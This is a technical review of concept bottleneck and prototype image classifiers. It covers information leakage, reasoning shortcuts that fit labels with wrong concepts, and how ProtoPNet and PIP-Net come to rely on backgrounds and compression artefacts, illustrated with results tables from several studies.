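In these experiments, leakage was a by-product of soft scores. Joint training directly encourages leakage, because the encoder can lower the label loss by putting any information that helps predict the label into any concept's score.

The incentive is strongest when the list lacks a concept that the label depends on. Mahinpei and colleagues generated points with three independent coordinates and labeled a point positive if at least two of them were positive. The concepts were "first coordinate positive" and "second coordinate positive", and the third coordinate had no concept. For half of the points, the two concepts have the same value, which determines the label. For the rest, the label depends entirely on the third coordinate. The best possible accuracy from the true concepts is therefore 75%, which a network trained on them reached.

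A jointly trained model with the same two concepts exceeded 90%. Each of its two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mahinpei and colleagues then gave the model an extra, unnamed unit, hoping it would take up the missing information and keep it out of the named concepts. It did not do so consistently, and the named scores still contained information about the missing coordinate.

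The same mechanism could hide a background shortcut. If a list of bird attributes has no word for the scene, and the scene helps predict the label in the training data, joint training rewards an encoder that mixes information about the scene into the "hooked beak" concept.

The most direct remedy is to pass concepts to the inference layer only as yes-or-no values. The loss in accuracy varies between studies. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 67.3% on CUB with yes-or-no concepts and 67.5% with soft ones. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap for jointly trained models, 65.0% against 70.8%. Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues tried to recover it by running the encoder many times with random units switched off, rounding each result and averaging the answers. On a task where uncertainty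 about the concept was informative, accuracy rose from 52% with plain rounding to 95%, and on the tasks designed to reveal leakage it stayed near chance.

Rounding the scores does not restore locality, though. In the invented model, a cut-off at 0.5 removes the effect of the water when the beak is in full view, since scores of 1.0 and 0.6 both become "yes" and scores of 0.4 and 0 both become "no". But a half-hidden beak scores 0.3 on land and 0.7 on water, so the rounded score for a seabird's beak still changes from "no" to "yes" when the same bird is shown on water instead of land.

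### Measuring leakage in recent models

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measured leakage in CBMs whose concept annotations come from large pretrained models. They first ranked the concepts from least to most correlated with the label. They then trained pairs of simple classifiers on the first concept, the first two, and so on, giving one classifier the true values and the other the model's scores. They counted the difference as leakage wherever the scores predicted the label better than the true values did. Finally, they averaged the differences and rescaled the result to a maximum of 1.

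For each dataset, all models used the same list of concepts. In CelebA, the label was the celebrity's gender and the concepts were 39 other attributes, such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick". Shapes3d contains computer-drawn objects.

| Source of the concept annotations | CelebA | Shapes3d | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| CLIP, similarity scores used directly | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
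| CLIP, scores used to train an encoder | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a phrase | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

On CelebA, every model predicted gender almost perfectly, even though the models trained without human annotations had much less accurate concepts. They all outperformed a classifier that received the true values of all 39 attributes, so their concept scores must have contained information about the faces that isn't in any of those attributes. This was also true of the model trained on human annotations, and the concepts "big lips" and "bald" seem to have leaked the most information.

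Low values can be misleading. On Shapes3d, the model annotated by Grounding DINO leaked little, but its label predictions were close to random, so it had little information to leak. The measure also counts only how much more information the scores carry than the true concepts, so a score that lost some of its own concept's information and gained as much from the background would register as zero. A high value doesn't show that the leaked information is a shortcut, either. On CelebA, it may include facial features that indicate gender just as well in other photographs.

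In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information that the scores add about the label once the true concepts are known. They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts and the scores, then compare how well each predicts the label. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimate moved in the right direction in nearly all settings, though how steadily it did so depended on the type of classifier. Some estimates were negative, which the true quantity cannot be. This measure would also be zero for the invented model, because the true beak already determines the label.

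Leakage measures do not replace tests of locality. Raman and colleagues compared their adversarial test with two established leakage scores, which did not distinguish encoders that satisfied locality from those that did not. Adding a direct connection from the input to the label that bypasses the concepts, a known remedy for leakage, left the adversarial result near 1 for deep encoders.

### The dispute over benign leakage

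Most researchers have treated leakage as a defect to remove, and recent work suggests that removing it need not lower accuracy. Galliamov and colleagues penalized the total information that the concept scores carry about the image, while training the scores to remain useful for predicting the label. For a jointly trained CBM with soft scores on CUB, the penalty reduced a standard measure of leakage between concepts from 4.7 to 2.0, and accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, accuracy changed only slightly, rising in some cases and falling in others.

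Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal. The list of concepts is nearly always incomplete, partly because nobody can name in advance everything a task will require, and a model without leakage can use only what the list covers. With 22 of the 112 CUB concepts, a CBM with minimal leakage identified the right species in 47.6% of images. A model that also had 500 unnamed units reached 73.3% and predicted the named concepts almost as well.

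Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. To state them, he divides the model's representation into the parts that stand for the named concepts and a remainder, R. With X for the image and C for the listed concepts, the first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

The remainder keeps all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the listed concepts. The second condition, localization, is that each named concept contributes to the label only through its own part of the representation, which a user's correction overwrites. Corrections then work as intended and leave the rest of the information intact.

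To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the error on the label when every named concept is set to its true value. With this term, models that had hardly responded to corrections became responsive. The inference layer also came to weight the named concepts much as the low-leakage CBM does. For each species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the model with 500 unnamed units included an average of 4.3 of the low-leakage CBM's top five. The overlap was 4.5 between two low-leakage CBMs trained from different random starts, and only 2.0 when the model with unnamed units was trained without the extra term.

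The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Galliamov and colleagues obtained their accuracy gains with the complete list of CUB concepts, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga's argument concerns incomplete lists. Galliamov and colleagues also found that leakage grows as the list shrinks. When they removed the most predictive half of the concepts, their leakage measure rose from 4.7 to 16.3 without the penalty and to about 13 with it. The defence of leakage is convincing for someone who has a short list and needs an accurate model that accepts corrections.

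Leaked information can itself be a shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that this worry is legitimate but sets it aside because shortcuts are a general problem of neural networks, not one specific to concept-based models. This is partly true, since a model with no leakage can still rely on a named concept such as "lake", or on a "beak" score that the encoder computes from the water.

But the conditions for benign leakage do not separate useful information from shortcuts. Sufficiency refers to whatever predicts the label in the data at hand. A remainder can satisfy it by carrying an unlisted wing pattern, or by carrying the water background and a few details that identify the exceptions. Localization does not help, because correcting "hooked beak" leaves the remainder, including the water, unchanged. There is also some tension in the argument that localization should arise in training, because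 the argument relies on simplicity bias, which also favours an easy background over a difficult feature of the bird.

The comparison of the five largest weights is also inconclusive. It shows that the named concepts kept their relative importance, but 500 unnamed units with small individual weights can still have a large combined effect on the label.

The penalty used by Galliamov and colleagues has a similar limitation. It discourages information about the image in general but preserves information that predicts the label, which in Waterbirds includes the background. Both studies also rely mainly on results from the standard CUB test photographs. Any link between species and scenery in the training photographs probably holds in the test photographs too, so we cannot tell from higher test accuracy whether the extra information came from the bird or its surroundings.

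## Why correct labels do not fix what a concept means

An encoder that loses locality or leaks information may still score roughly the intended concept. But when training uses only labels, a concept can come to mean something quite different without causing any wrong predictions. Researchers first studied this problem in neuro-symbolic models, which combine a neural network that detects concepts with a logical rule that people write in advance.

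*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose training corrects only the decision to stop or go. An encoder that turns on "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights will always lead to the right decision, because the rule treats the two alike. But if a new rule lets the car drive on in an emergency when no pedestrian is on the road, the car could hit a pedestrian because the encoder detected only a red light.

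### Reasoning shortcuts and joint reasoning shortcuts

The car's encoder is an example of a reasoning shortcut. The inference layer is fixed and correct, but the model predicts the right labels from concepts with the wrong meanings. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) characterised reasoning shortcuts as unintended optima, meaning solutions that fit the training objective as well as the intended one does.

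Most concept-based classifiers also learn their inference layer, which leaves more room for error. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of reasoning shortcuts to these models. A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that fits the training labels perfectly even though its encoder, its inference layer or both differ from the intended ones. "Shortcut" here refers to the model's whole solution to the task, not to a feature of the data such as a water background.

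In their notation, g stands for the true concepts of an input, α for the map from the true concepts to the model's concepts, β for the model's inference layer and β* for the true rule. In the intended model, α leaves the concepts unchanged and β equals β*.

Bortolotti and colleagues also accept models that differ from this one only in naming. A model may store every 3 as "7" and every 7 as "3", as long as its inference layer undoes the swap. It may list the concepts in a different order. A person could discover such a renaming by comparing the model's concepts with some annotated images. But if the model stores 3 and 7 under the same code, no renaming can separate them again.

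### The digit example

The task is to predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd (label 1) or even (label 0). The intended model recognises each digit from 0 to 9 and checks whether the sum is odd. The training data contain pairs of even digits, pairs of odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one, but no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one.

A model could extract only one bit from each digit, 1 for odd and 0 for even, and subtract the second bit from the first.

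| Digits | In training? | True label | Bits | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 | Yes | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3, 5 | Yes | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 7, 2 | Yes | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 2, 7 | No | 1 | 0, 1 | −1 |

The model is right on every kind of pair in the training data, but it outputs −1 for the missing kind, an even digit followed by an odd one. The closest model that outputs only 0 or 1 would answer "odd" only when the first digit is odd and the second is even, so it would mislabel every missing pair. Both parts of the original model are wrong, since its concepts are parities instead of digits and its inference layer subtracts.

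A different model could extract the same two bits and answer "odd" whenever they differ. Its labels would be correct for all pairs, including the missing ones, so testing them could not reveal the shortcut. It is still a joint reasoning shortcut because its concepts do not distinguish a 3 from a 5. The error would appear only if someone read the concepts as digits or reused them for another task, such as computing the sum.

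The inference layer can also be the only faulty part. A model could recognise all ten digits correctly and still give wrong answers for pairs of digits it never saw in training.

### Why the likelihood cannot choose between them

Training searches for the model with the highest likelihood, the probability it assigns to the training labels. The log-likelihood is the sum of log p(label | image) over the training set. Each term is at most 0 and equals 0 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1.

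The concepts affect this sum only through the label, which is β(α(g)). For every pair in the training data, the intended model and the subtraction model both satisfy

β(α(g)) = β*(g)

Both models therefore reach the maximum of 0. More images of the same kinds of pairs would not help, because each new image adds the same term for both.

Which solution the network learns then depends on something other than the likelihood, such as simplicity bias. This bias favours the subtraction model, which needs two codes and one operation, over a model with ten codes and a correct answer for each of the 100 pairs.

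### Counting the wrong solutions

To find out when the labels do determine the concepts, Bortolotti and colleagues count the solutions that fit. They assume that the true concepts can always be recovered from the input and that the true concepts determine the label. The number of joint reasoning shortcuts is then

(number of pairs α, β with β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data) − (number of intended pairs)

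This count includes only deterministic models, which always assign the same codes to the same true concepts and the same label to the same codes.

A version with only the digits 0 and 1 is small enough to count the shortcuts by hand. Suppose one encoder reads each digit separately and has two codes available. It must give the digits different codes, because otherwise 0 + 0 and 1 + 0 would receive the same label. There are two ways to assign the codes. If the training data contain all four pairs, the labels determine the inference layer's output for every pair of codes. The two models that fit differ only in the names of the codes, so both are intended and there are no shortcuts.

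If the pair (0, 1) is missing from the data, the inference layer can give it either label. Four models then fit the data, and two of them mislabel that pair.

Adding the digit 2, with a third code, creates shortcuts even when the training data contain all nine pairs. There are six ways for the encoder to give 0 and 2 the same code and 1 a different one. The labels then determine the output for the four pairs of codes in use, but the other five outputs could each be 0 or 1. This gives 2⁵ = 32 possible inference layers for each encoder, or 192 joint shortcuts in total. Bortolotti and colleagues report 384 because they also allow the two concepts to be swapped.

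For the next size up, they report 63 reasoning shortcuts when the inference layer is fixed and about 111,000 joint shortcuts when the model learns it. (They describe this case as the digits 0 to 4, but the numbers fit the four digits 0 to 3.) Learning the inference layer does add wrong solutions, but many fewer than the difference between these counts, because most of the joint shortcuts differ only in their outputs for codes that the model never uses. Counting each set of duplicates once leaves about 127 joint shortcuts. With eight digits, there are about 262,000 reasoning shortcuts and 4.2 million joint shortcuts without duplicates.

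### When the labels identify the concepts

By the main theorem, if there are no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that reaches the maximum likelihood has the intended concepts and inference layer, apart from renaming. The theorem also assumes that when an encoder divides its probability between two sets of codes that lead to different labels, the inference layer is less confident than it would be for at least one of those sets alone. A model with such an encoder therefore cannot give the correct label a probability of 1, so it falls short of the maximum likelihood.

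An ordinary CBM can violate this condition, depending on the weights in its inference layer. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the weights are peaked enough, meaning roughly that they strongly favour a single label for each set of codes. In a CBM they trained to add digits, the condition held for 95% of the combinations they checked, and the largest violation was about 0.001. These CBMs also can approach the maximum likelihood but not attain it, because their output function, the softmax, never reaches a probability of exactly 1.

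Digit addition, where the label is the sum itself, has no joint shortcuts if the training data include all 100 pairs of digits. If an encoder gave 3 and 4 the same code, then 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 would receive the same label, although the sums are 6 and 8. The same argument applies to any two digits, so each needs its own code. The 100 pairs then determine the whole inference layer.

### What trained models learned

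Bortolotti and colleagues tested these predictions on models trained with labels only. They used digit addition, the odd-or-even task with all pairs present, and Clevr, a set of computer-drawn scenes in which a logical rule determines the class (for example, one class requires a large cube and a large cylinder). They gave one model, DeepProbLog, the correct rule in advance. The others, including a CBM without concept annotations, learned their inference layers.

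The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and run from 0 to 1. The researchers scored the concepts after renaming them to best match the annotations. They scored the inference layer by giving it the true concepts under the same renaming. DPL* is a version of DeepProbLog that learns the rule, and SENN must also reconstruct the image from its concepts.

| Task | Model | Labels | Concepts | Inference layer |
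|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | CBM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Addition | DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | Fixed |
| Odd or even | CBM | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Odd or even | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | Fixed |
| Odd or even | DPL* | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Odd or even | SENN | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Clevr | CBM | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Clevr | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | Fixed |

On addition, where the theorem applies, the CBM learned the digits almost perfectly without seeing a digit label. On the other tasks, the models predicted the labels well from mostly wrong concepts, even DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule.

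DPL*'s concept score of 0.07 is what a model would get if it used only two codes, one for odd digits and one for even. Under the best renaming, the "odd" code can match only one odd digit, say 3. Every 3 receives that code, but only a fifth of the images with that code are 3s, which gives an F1 of one third. One even digit also scores one third and the other eight digits score zero, so the average is 0.07. The model also left 80% of the available codes unused, which is consistent with using two codes out of ten.

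The inference-layer scores near 0.5 are no better than guessing, but they are weaker evidence of faulty reasoning than they appear. A model that uses only two codes never had to learn outputs for the other eight, so it will do badly when given all ten digits, even if it combines its own two codes correctly.

The researchers also used BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images annotated with driving actions and 21 concepts. The concept scores were again low, at 0.43 for the CBM and 0.44 for DeepProbLog. But neither model came close to fitting the labels, with label scores of only 0.62 and 0.69. Poor training could explain the wrong concepts, so the result is not clear evidence of joint reasoning shortcuts in real photographs.

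### What the mitigations achieved

To measure how much worse the CBM does on new digit combinations, Bortolotti and colleagues trained it on the version of the odd-or-even task that lacks pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one. They varied two kinds of supervision. Concept supervision trains the encoder with labels for the digits in the images, and inference-layer supervision trains that layer directly on the true digits and their task labels.

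| Concept supervision | Inference-layer supervision | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | Full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Full | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Full | Full | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without supervision, the CBM was wrong on almost every missing pair. Random guessing would have done much better, so the model had evidently learned a definite rule that fails on these pairs, as subtraction does. Full concept supervision raised the score only to 0.40. This supervision corrects the encoder, but the inference layer still has no data on the missing combination. Only the CBM with both kinds of supervision predicted the missing pairs well.

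Concept annotations are expensive, so the researchers also tried three additions to the training loss that do not need them:

- A reconstruction term requires the model to redraw the image from its concepts and some extra variables for handwriting style. In principle, it should stop the model from merging digits.
- An entropy term rewards the model for using all its codes equally often.
- A contrastive term pushes the model to give similar codes to altered versions of the same image and different codes to different images.

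On the odd-or-even task, none of these three methods improved the concepts or the inference layer beyond what concept supervision achieved, even when the researchers combined them. Contrastive training made the CBM use more of its codes, but this is only a partial success because a model can use all ten codes and still spread images of the digit 3 across several of them. SENN used nearly all its codes on this task, but its concept score was 0.49.

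All the models in these experiments processed each digit or object separately, which is a useful constraint. An encoder that processes both digits together has more ways to fit the labels, such as storing the answer itself as its first concept. Bortolotti and colleagues also discuss training on several tasks that share concepts. For example, adding the sum as a second label in the digit task would force the encoder to separate the digits, but suitable extra labels may be hard to find. Marconato and colleagues conclude that preventing reasoning shortcuts without substantial annotation costs remains an open problem.

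Another approach is to leave the ambiguity in place and make the model's confidence reflect it. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) treats reasoning shortcuts as symmetries, which are relabelings of the concepts that leave the output unchanged. The method averages a model's concept probabilities over all such relabelings. The label predictions stay the same, but the model becomes uncertain about concepts that the labels cannot distinguish. On digit tasks, its confidence in the concepts was more accurate than that of an ensemble trained for the same purpose. However, the method needs a known rule to find the symmetries, and a bird classifier with a learned inference layer has no such rule.

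### How far the argument applies to real images

Datasets of photographs often violate the theorem's assumptions. When a bird's tail is out of view, the image does not determine the tail's colour. The listed concepts also do not always determine the label, since two species can share every attribute on a short list. Bortolotti and colleagues note earlier results suggesting that reasoning shortcuts may be unavoidable when the concepts do not determine the label.

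The condition that no shortcuts exist is even harder to satisfy. The theorem allows the inference layer to take any form, so a single combination of concepts missing from the training data leaves at least one output undetermined. In Koh and colleagues' version of CUB, 112 yes-or-no attributes allow about 5 × 10³³ combinations. The training data contain at most 200 combinations, because there are 200 species and every bird of a species receives the same attributes.

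Restricting the inference layer can compensate for missing combinations, because a sparse linear layer cannot assign an arbitrary label to each one. Bortolotti and colleagues mention concurrent work proving that a CBM variant with a sparsity penalty recovers the intended concepts. But the restriction helps only if the true rule has the permitted form. In the digit example, a linear layer can subtract one parity bit from the other, but it cannot output "odd" exactly when the bits differ. The totals for (0, 1) and (1, 0) must have the same sum as those for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the first two cannot both be above a cut-off while the other two are below it. A linear layer would therefore favour the shortcut, which is why the CBM in the digit experiments had a weight for each combination of two digits.

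These difficulties mostly weaken the theorem's guarantee that labels identify the concepts, which requires all its assumptions to hold. The warning that labels can fail to identify the concepts still stands, because one wrong solution that fits the data is enough to prove it. How much this matters depends on how a model gets its concepts. Prototype classifiers are vulnerable to this problem because they learn their concepts from labels alone. In Post-hoc CBMs, training on labels cannot change what the concepts mean, but it can still produce a wrong inference layer.

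The digit example also differs from a dataset in which the background merely correlates with the label. Both digits are legitimate evidence, but the subtraction model combines them incorrectly, so there is no undesired concept to delete. Giving more weight to rare training images would not help either, because the training data contain no examples of the missing combination.

In Waterbirds, by contrast, the background is not legitimate evidence, and the training data contain all four combinations of bird and background. A rule based on the background alone therefore makes errors in training, and a model that uses the bird achieves a higher likelihood. A network can still rely on the background if it memorises the exceptions, but the theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the model fits the whole distribution of images, not just a finite sample.

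Both problems occur when the correlation is perfect, as in the version of Waterbirds where Kirichenko and colleagues put every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. Four rules then fit the labels equally well: classify by the bird, classify by the background, answer "waterbird" only if both indicate it, or answer "waterbird" if either does. As in the digit example, more images of the same kind could not determine which rule is right.

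## How prototype classifiers learn backgrounds and artefacts

The losses that shape a prototype classifier's concepts do not depend on whether a patch shows the object or its surroundings, so a strip of sea can become a prototype as easily as a beak. Bontempelli and colleagues list sky, sea, foliage and the text printed on lung X-rays among the shortcuts that ProtoPNet models have learned as prototypes.

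### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

ProtoPNet's encoder is a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, with two small layers added on top. Each of the 49 cells in its grid, like each prototype, is a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. If d² is the squared distance between a prototype and a cell, the similarity score from the sparrow example, also called the prototype's activation, is

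log(d² + 1) − log(d² + ε)

With ε = 0.0001, it takes these values:

| d² | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 9.21 | 4.61 | 2.40 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

The sparrow's scores of 3.954 and 1.447 correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Because the curve is steep near zero, close matches dominate a class's total. One exact match adds as much as thirteen matches at a squared distance of 1.

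The model uses only the closest cell for each prototype, so the score does not depend on where in the photograph the match occurs. A watermark in a corner can therefore affect the score as much as a head in the centre.

Training has three stages. In the first, Chen and colleagues hold the final layer's weights at their starting values and adjust the encoder and the prototypes together. They minimise the classification error plus a weighted sum of two other terms:

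- The clustering loss is the smallest squared distance between any cell of an image and any prototype of the image's own class, averaged over the training images. It is low when every image has at least one cell close to one of its class's prototypes.
- The separation loss is the smallest squared distance between any cell of an image and any prototype of another class, averaged in the same way and multiplied by −1. It is low when images stay far from the prototypes of other classes.

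The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the closest cell from any training image of the same class, so the model can display each prototype as a patch of a real photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only slightly and the two highest class totals are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a gap of at least 13.9, so the guarantee covers only very confident predictions.

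The third stage refits the final layer, with a penalty that pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero.

### Why the losses favour shortcuts

Bontempelli and colleagues give the example of the crested auklet, a bird species whose training images all contain a small blue square. The square looks the same in every image, while the bird's head changes with pose, lighting and distance from the camera. The table compares the square and the head as candidate prototypes, using invented distances.

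| Candidate | d², auklet images | d², other species | Activation, auklet images | Activation, other species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.47 | 1.25 |
| Blue square | 0.01 | 1.50 | 4.61 | 0.51 |

The square lowers every term of the loss more than the head does. It is closer to the auklet images, which lowers the clustering loss, and further from images of other species, which lowers the separation loss. It also reduces the classification error more, because its activation differs by 4.1 between auklets and other birds, while the head's differs by only 0.2.

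The clustering loss also uses only the closest prototype. Once one of the auklet's ten prototypes matches the square, the loss for that class is close to zero, and the other nine have almost no effect on it. They can still learn from the classification error, but the square has already removed much of that error. Projection does not correct the problem either, because every auklet image contains a nearly identical square, so a prototype of the square barely moves.

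The separation loss discourages backgrounds that several classes share. If one species of gull had a prototype of open sea, photographs of other gulls would match it too, which would raise the separation loss and the classification error. Some shared backgrounds become prototypes anyway. Chen and colleagues found that a prototype whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes usually shows background, and they remove such prototypes automatically.

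This protection works best when many classes share a few habitats, as in CUB. Waterbirds has only two classes, and going by the group sizes, 98% of its training images with a land background show landbirds. The patches nearest to a bamboo prototype would come almost entirely from one class, so the automatic pruning would probably keep that prototype. The final layer would keep it too, because the penalty in the third stage does not apply to the weight between a prototype and its own class.

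The original experiments could reveal little of this because Chen and colleagues mostly trained on photographs cropped to the bird. With whole photographs, three individual models were 4 to 6 percentage points less accurate. Some of that loss probably came from the birds being smaller in the frame, so it does not measure how much the models relied on the background.

### PIP-Net

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different fault in ProtoPNet, whose losses pull all images of a class towards the same prototypes. In the paper's toy task, two cartoon children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. ProtoPNet could learn a single prototype that responds to both suns and dogs, even though a person would see nothing in common between its patches.

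PIP-Net avoids this by learning its prototypes before it uses any labels. Its encoder produces a finer grid (26 by 26 cells with the ConvNeXt network), and each cell holds one number per prototype. A softmax function makes the numbers in each cell positive and scales them to add up to 1, so each number acts as the probability that the cell shows that prototype. A prototype's presence score for the whole image is its highest value in any cell. Schlinge and colleagues note that PIP-Net does not need a projection step because its prototypes are outputs of the encoder instead of stored vectors.

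Two losses shape the prototypes in this first stage. To compute the alignment loss, the researchers make two versions of each image, altered in ways that a person would consider unimportant. The loss is low when matching cells in the two versions have the same prototype. For each cell, the loss is −log(z′ · z″), where z′ and z″ are the cell's lists of prototype probabilities in the two versions. If both versions assign the cell entirely to the same prototype, the loss is 0. If both divide it equally between the same two prototypes, the loss is 0.69, so training favours assigning each cell to a single prototype.

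The encoder could make this loss zero by assigning every cell of every image to one prototype. The second loss, the tanh loss, prevents this by penalizing any prototype that is absent from a batch of images. Before averaging, a prototype fully present in one image of the batch adds about 0.27 to the loss, and one present in ten images adds almost nothing. Nauta and colleagues chose this form because some prototypes, such as sky, naturally occur more often than others.

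After ten passes through the data, training adds the classification error to these losses. The final layer has no negative weights, and training pushes most of its weights towards zero. Classes can share prototypes, and on CUB the ConvNeXt version used 495 in total, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000. Only about four counted towards the predicted species in a typical image.

Like ProtoPNet's losses, PIP-Net's do not exclude backgrounds. The softmax forces the encoder to assign every cell to some prototype, including cells that show only background. Bamboo still looks like bamboo after the image is altered, so giving it its own prototype keeps the alignment loss low. PIP-Net can therefore learn a bamboo prototype before it uses any labels.

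Training on the labels then determines whether that prototype affects the classification. In Waterbirds, it predicts "landbird" well, so it gets a positive weight. PIP-Net's preference for few prototypes may increase its reliance on backgrounds, because a few land and water prototypes could classify about 95% of the training images correctly, while beaks and wings vary between species and need many more prototypes. PIP-Net also has no separation loss, so a single water prototype can add evidence for every class that often appears near water.

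Enouen and Galhotra found this pattern in a PIP-Net trained on Waterbirds. Two of its six most active prototypes showed bamboo, and these two had dominated the model's predictions.

On CUB, PIP-Net's prototypes mostly show parts of the bird. Nauta and colleagues measured each prototype's purity, the share of its ten most active patches that contain the same annotated body part. On test images, purity averaged 0.93 for PIP-Net with ConvNeXt and 0.46 for ProtoPNet. Much of the difference came from the choice of network, since PIP-Net reached only 0.65 with ResNet, the type of network used in the ProtoPNet they tested.

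Before training on the labels, the ConvNeXt version's purity was 0.60. One likely reason for the increase is that the background rarely indicates which of the 200 species a bird belongs to, so training on the labels left many background prototypes unused. In Waterbirds, however, the background helps predict the label. Some background prototypes remained in use even on CUB, and Nauta and colleagues mention ones for tree leaves and human skin.

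### How far to trust the displayed patch

Users can see the shortcut when a prototype shows bamboo, but it is harder to detect when the displayed patch shows a bird's head and the score depends on something else.

ProtoPNet draws its box around the highest 5% of values in the enlarged heat map. But each grid cell can depend on a much larger area of the image, called its receptive field. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* reports that in most networks used for these models, the average receptive field is the entire image. The smallest, in VGG19, covers about 70% of it.

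A receptive field includes every pixel that could affect a prototype's score, however slightly, so it sets only an upper limit on the pixels that matter. To measure which pixels matter, the same study started from random noise and restored the real pixels one at a time, beginning with those that the heat map ranked highest. If the heat map is accurate, the score should recover early. With VGG19, the score recovered only after 93% of the pixels were restored in the order given by the usual heat map, compared with 43% for a map based on the receptive fields. The usual map had therefore ranked many of the important pixels too low.

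The study's remedy, PixPNet, takes its prototypes from an earlier layer of the network, where each cell depends on a smaller area of the image. PixPNet's accuracy on CUB was 75.3% when the average receptive field covered about 10% of the image, and 80.1% when it covered 70%. With a smaller field, the displayed patch more accurately shows the area the prototype responds to, but that area can still be background, such as bamboo.

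Sacha and colleagues also tried to repair the models through training. One method covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. The other adds a loss that compares a prototype's activations on the whole image with its activations when everything outside the displayed box is black. The table gives results for ProtoPNet on CUB and on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models. Each figure is the decline in their test, which altered only the pixels outside the box.

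| Training method | Activation, CUB | Accuracy, CUB | Activation, Cars | Accuracy, Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7% | 8.2 points | 28.4% | 10.0 points |
| Random masking | 5.0% | 1.6 points | 28.3% | 10.4 points |
| Extra loss | 2.9% | 6.8 points | 1.7% | 10.2 points |
| Both | 1.7% | 2.5 points | 1.3% | 1.4 points |

Only the combination worked on both datasets. The extra loss alone kept the prototype's activation stable but hardly protected accuracy, so predictions can change even when the most active prototype's activation is stable. The combination left accuracy on unaltered photographs about the same, but the extra loss lengthened training by about 40%. Like PixPNet, these methods improve locality without favouring the bird over the background, so a prototype that responded only to bamboo inside its box would pass the test.

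Even a perfectly placed box would not show which property of the patch produced the match. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether patches that ProtoPNet represents as similar also look similar to people. They added imperceptible noise to photographs of birds. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head before the noise was added, although the model still predicted the right species.

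Such noise has to be designed, so it is unlikely to occur by accident. Their other experiment is closer to an ordinary dataset shortcut. They chose 100 of the 200 CUB species at random and saved those species' training images as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if the photographs came from two sources. The compression was barely visible, but it distinguished these species from the other 100.

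Hoffmann and colleagues then showed the trained models compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test images. Without compression, the activations of the matching prototypes dropped sharply and accuracy fell, even though the two versions look almost identical to a person. The models had evidently learned to use the compression. The explanation did not reveal this, because the displayed patches still showed parts of birds.

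Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute that prototypes are useful in general. They found that data augmentation and training on deliberately altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. PIP-Net's alignment loss applies a similar idea to the prototypes themselves, but it will probably help only with the kinds of alterations used in training.

Another response is to explain in more detail why the model matches a patch to a prototype. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measures how much different visual characteristics contribute to the match. This could correct a user who assumes that a prototype represents a bird's shape when the model responds mainly to another property. It would probably not reveal a compression artefact unless compression was one of the characteristics measured.

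### Judging a prototype

Enouen and Galhotra asked six computer science students to decide which prototypes a model should not use. Two students reviewed each trained PIP-Net model, which had roughly 100 to 200 prototypes. For each prototype, they saw the ten training patches that activated it most and could open three full images showing where it was active.

Average agreement between students was 97.9% on Waterbirds, where the bamboo was easy to recognise, and 82.4% on MetaShift, where single prototypes mixed several things. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) observes that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes that have no clear meaning.

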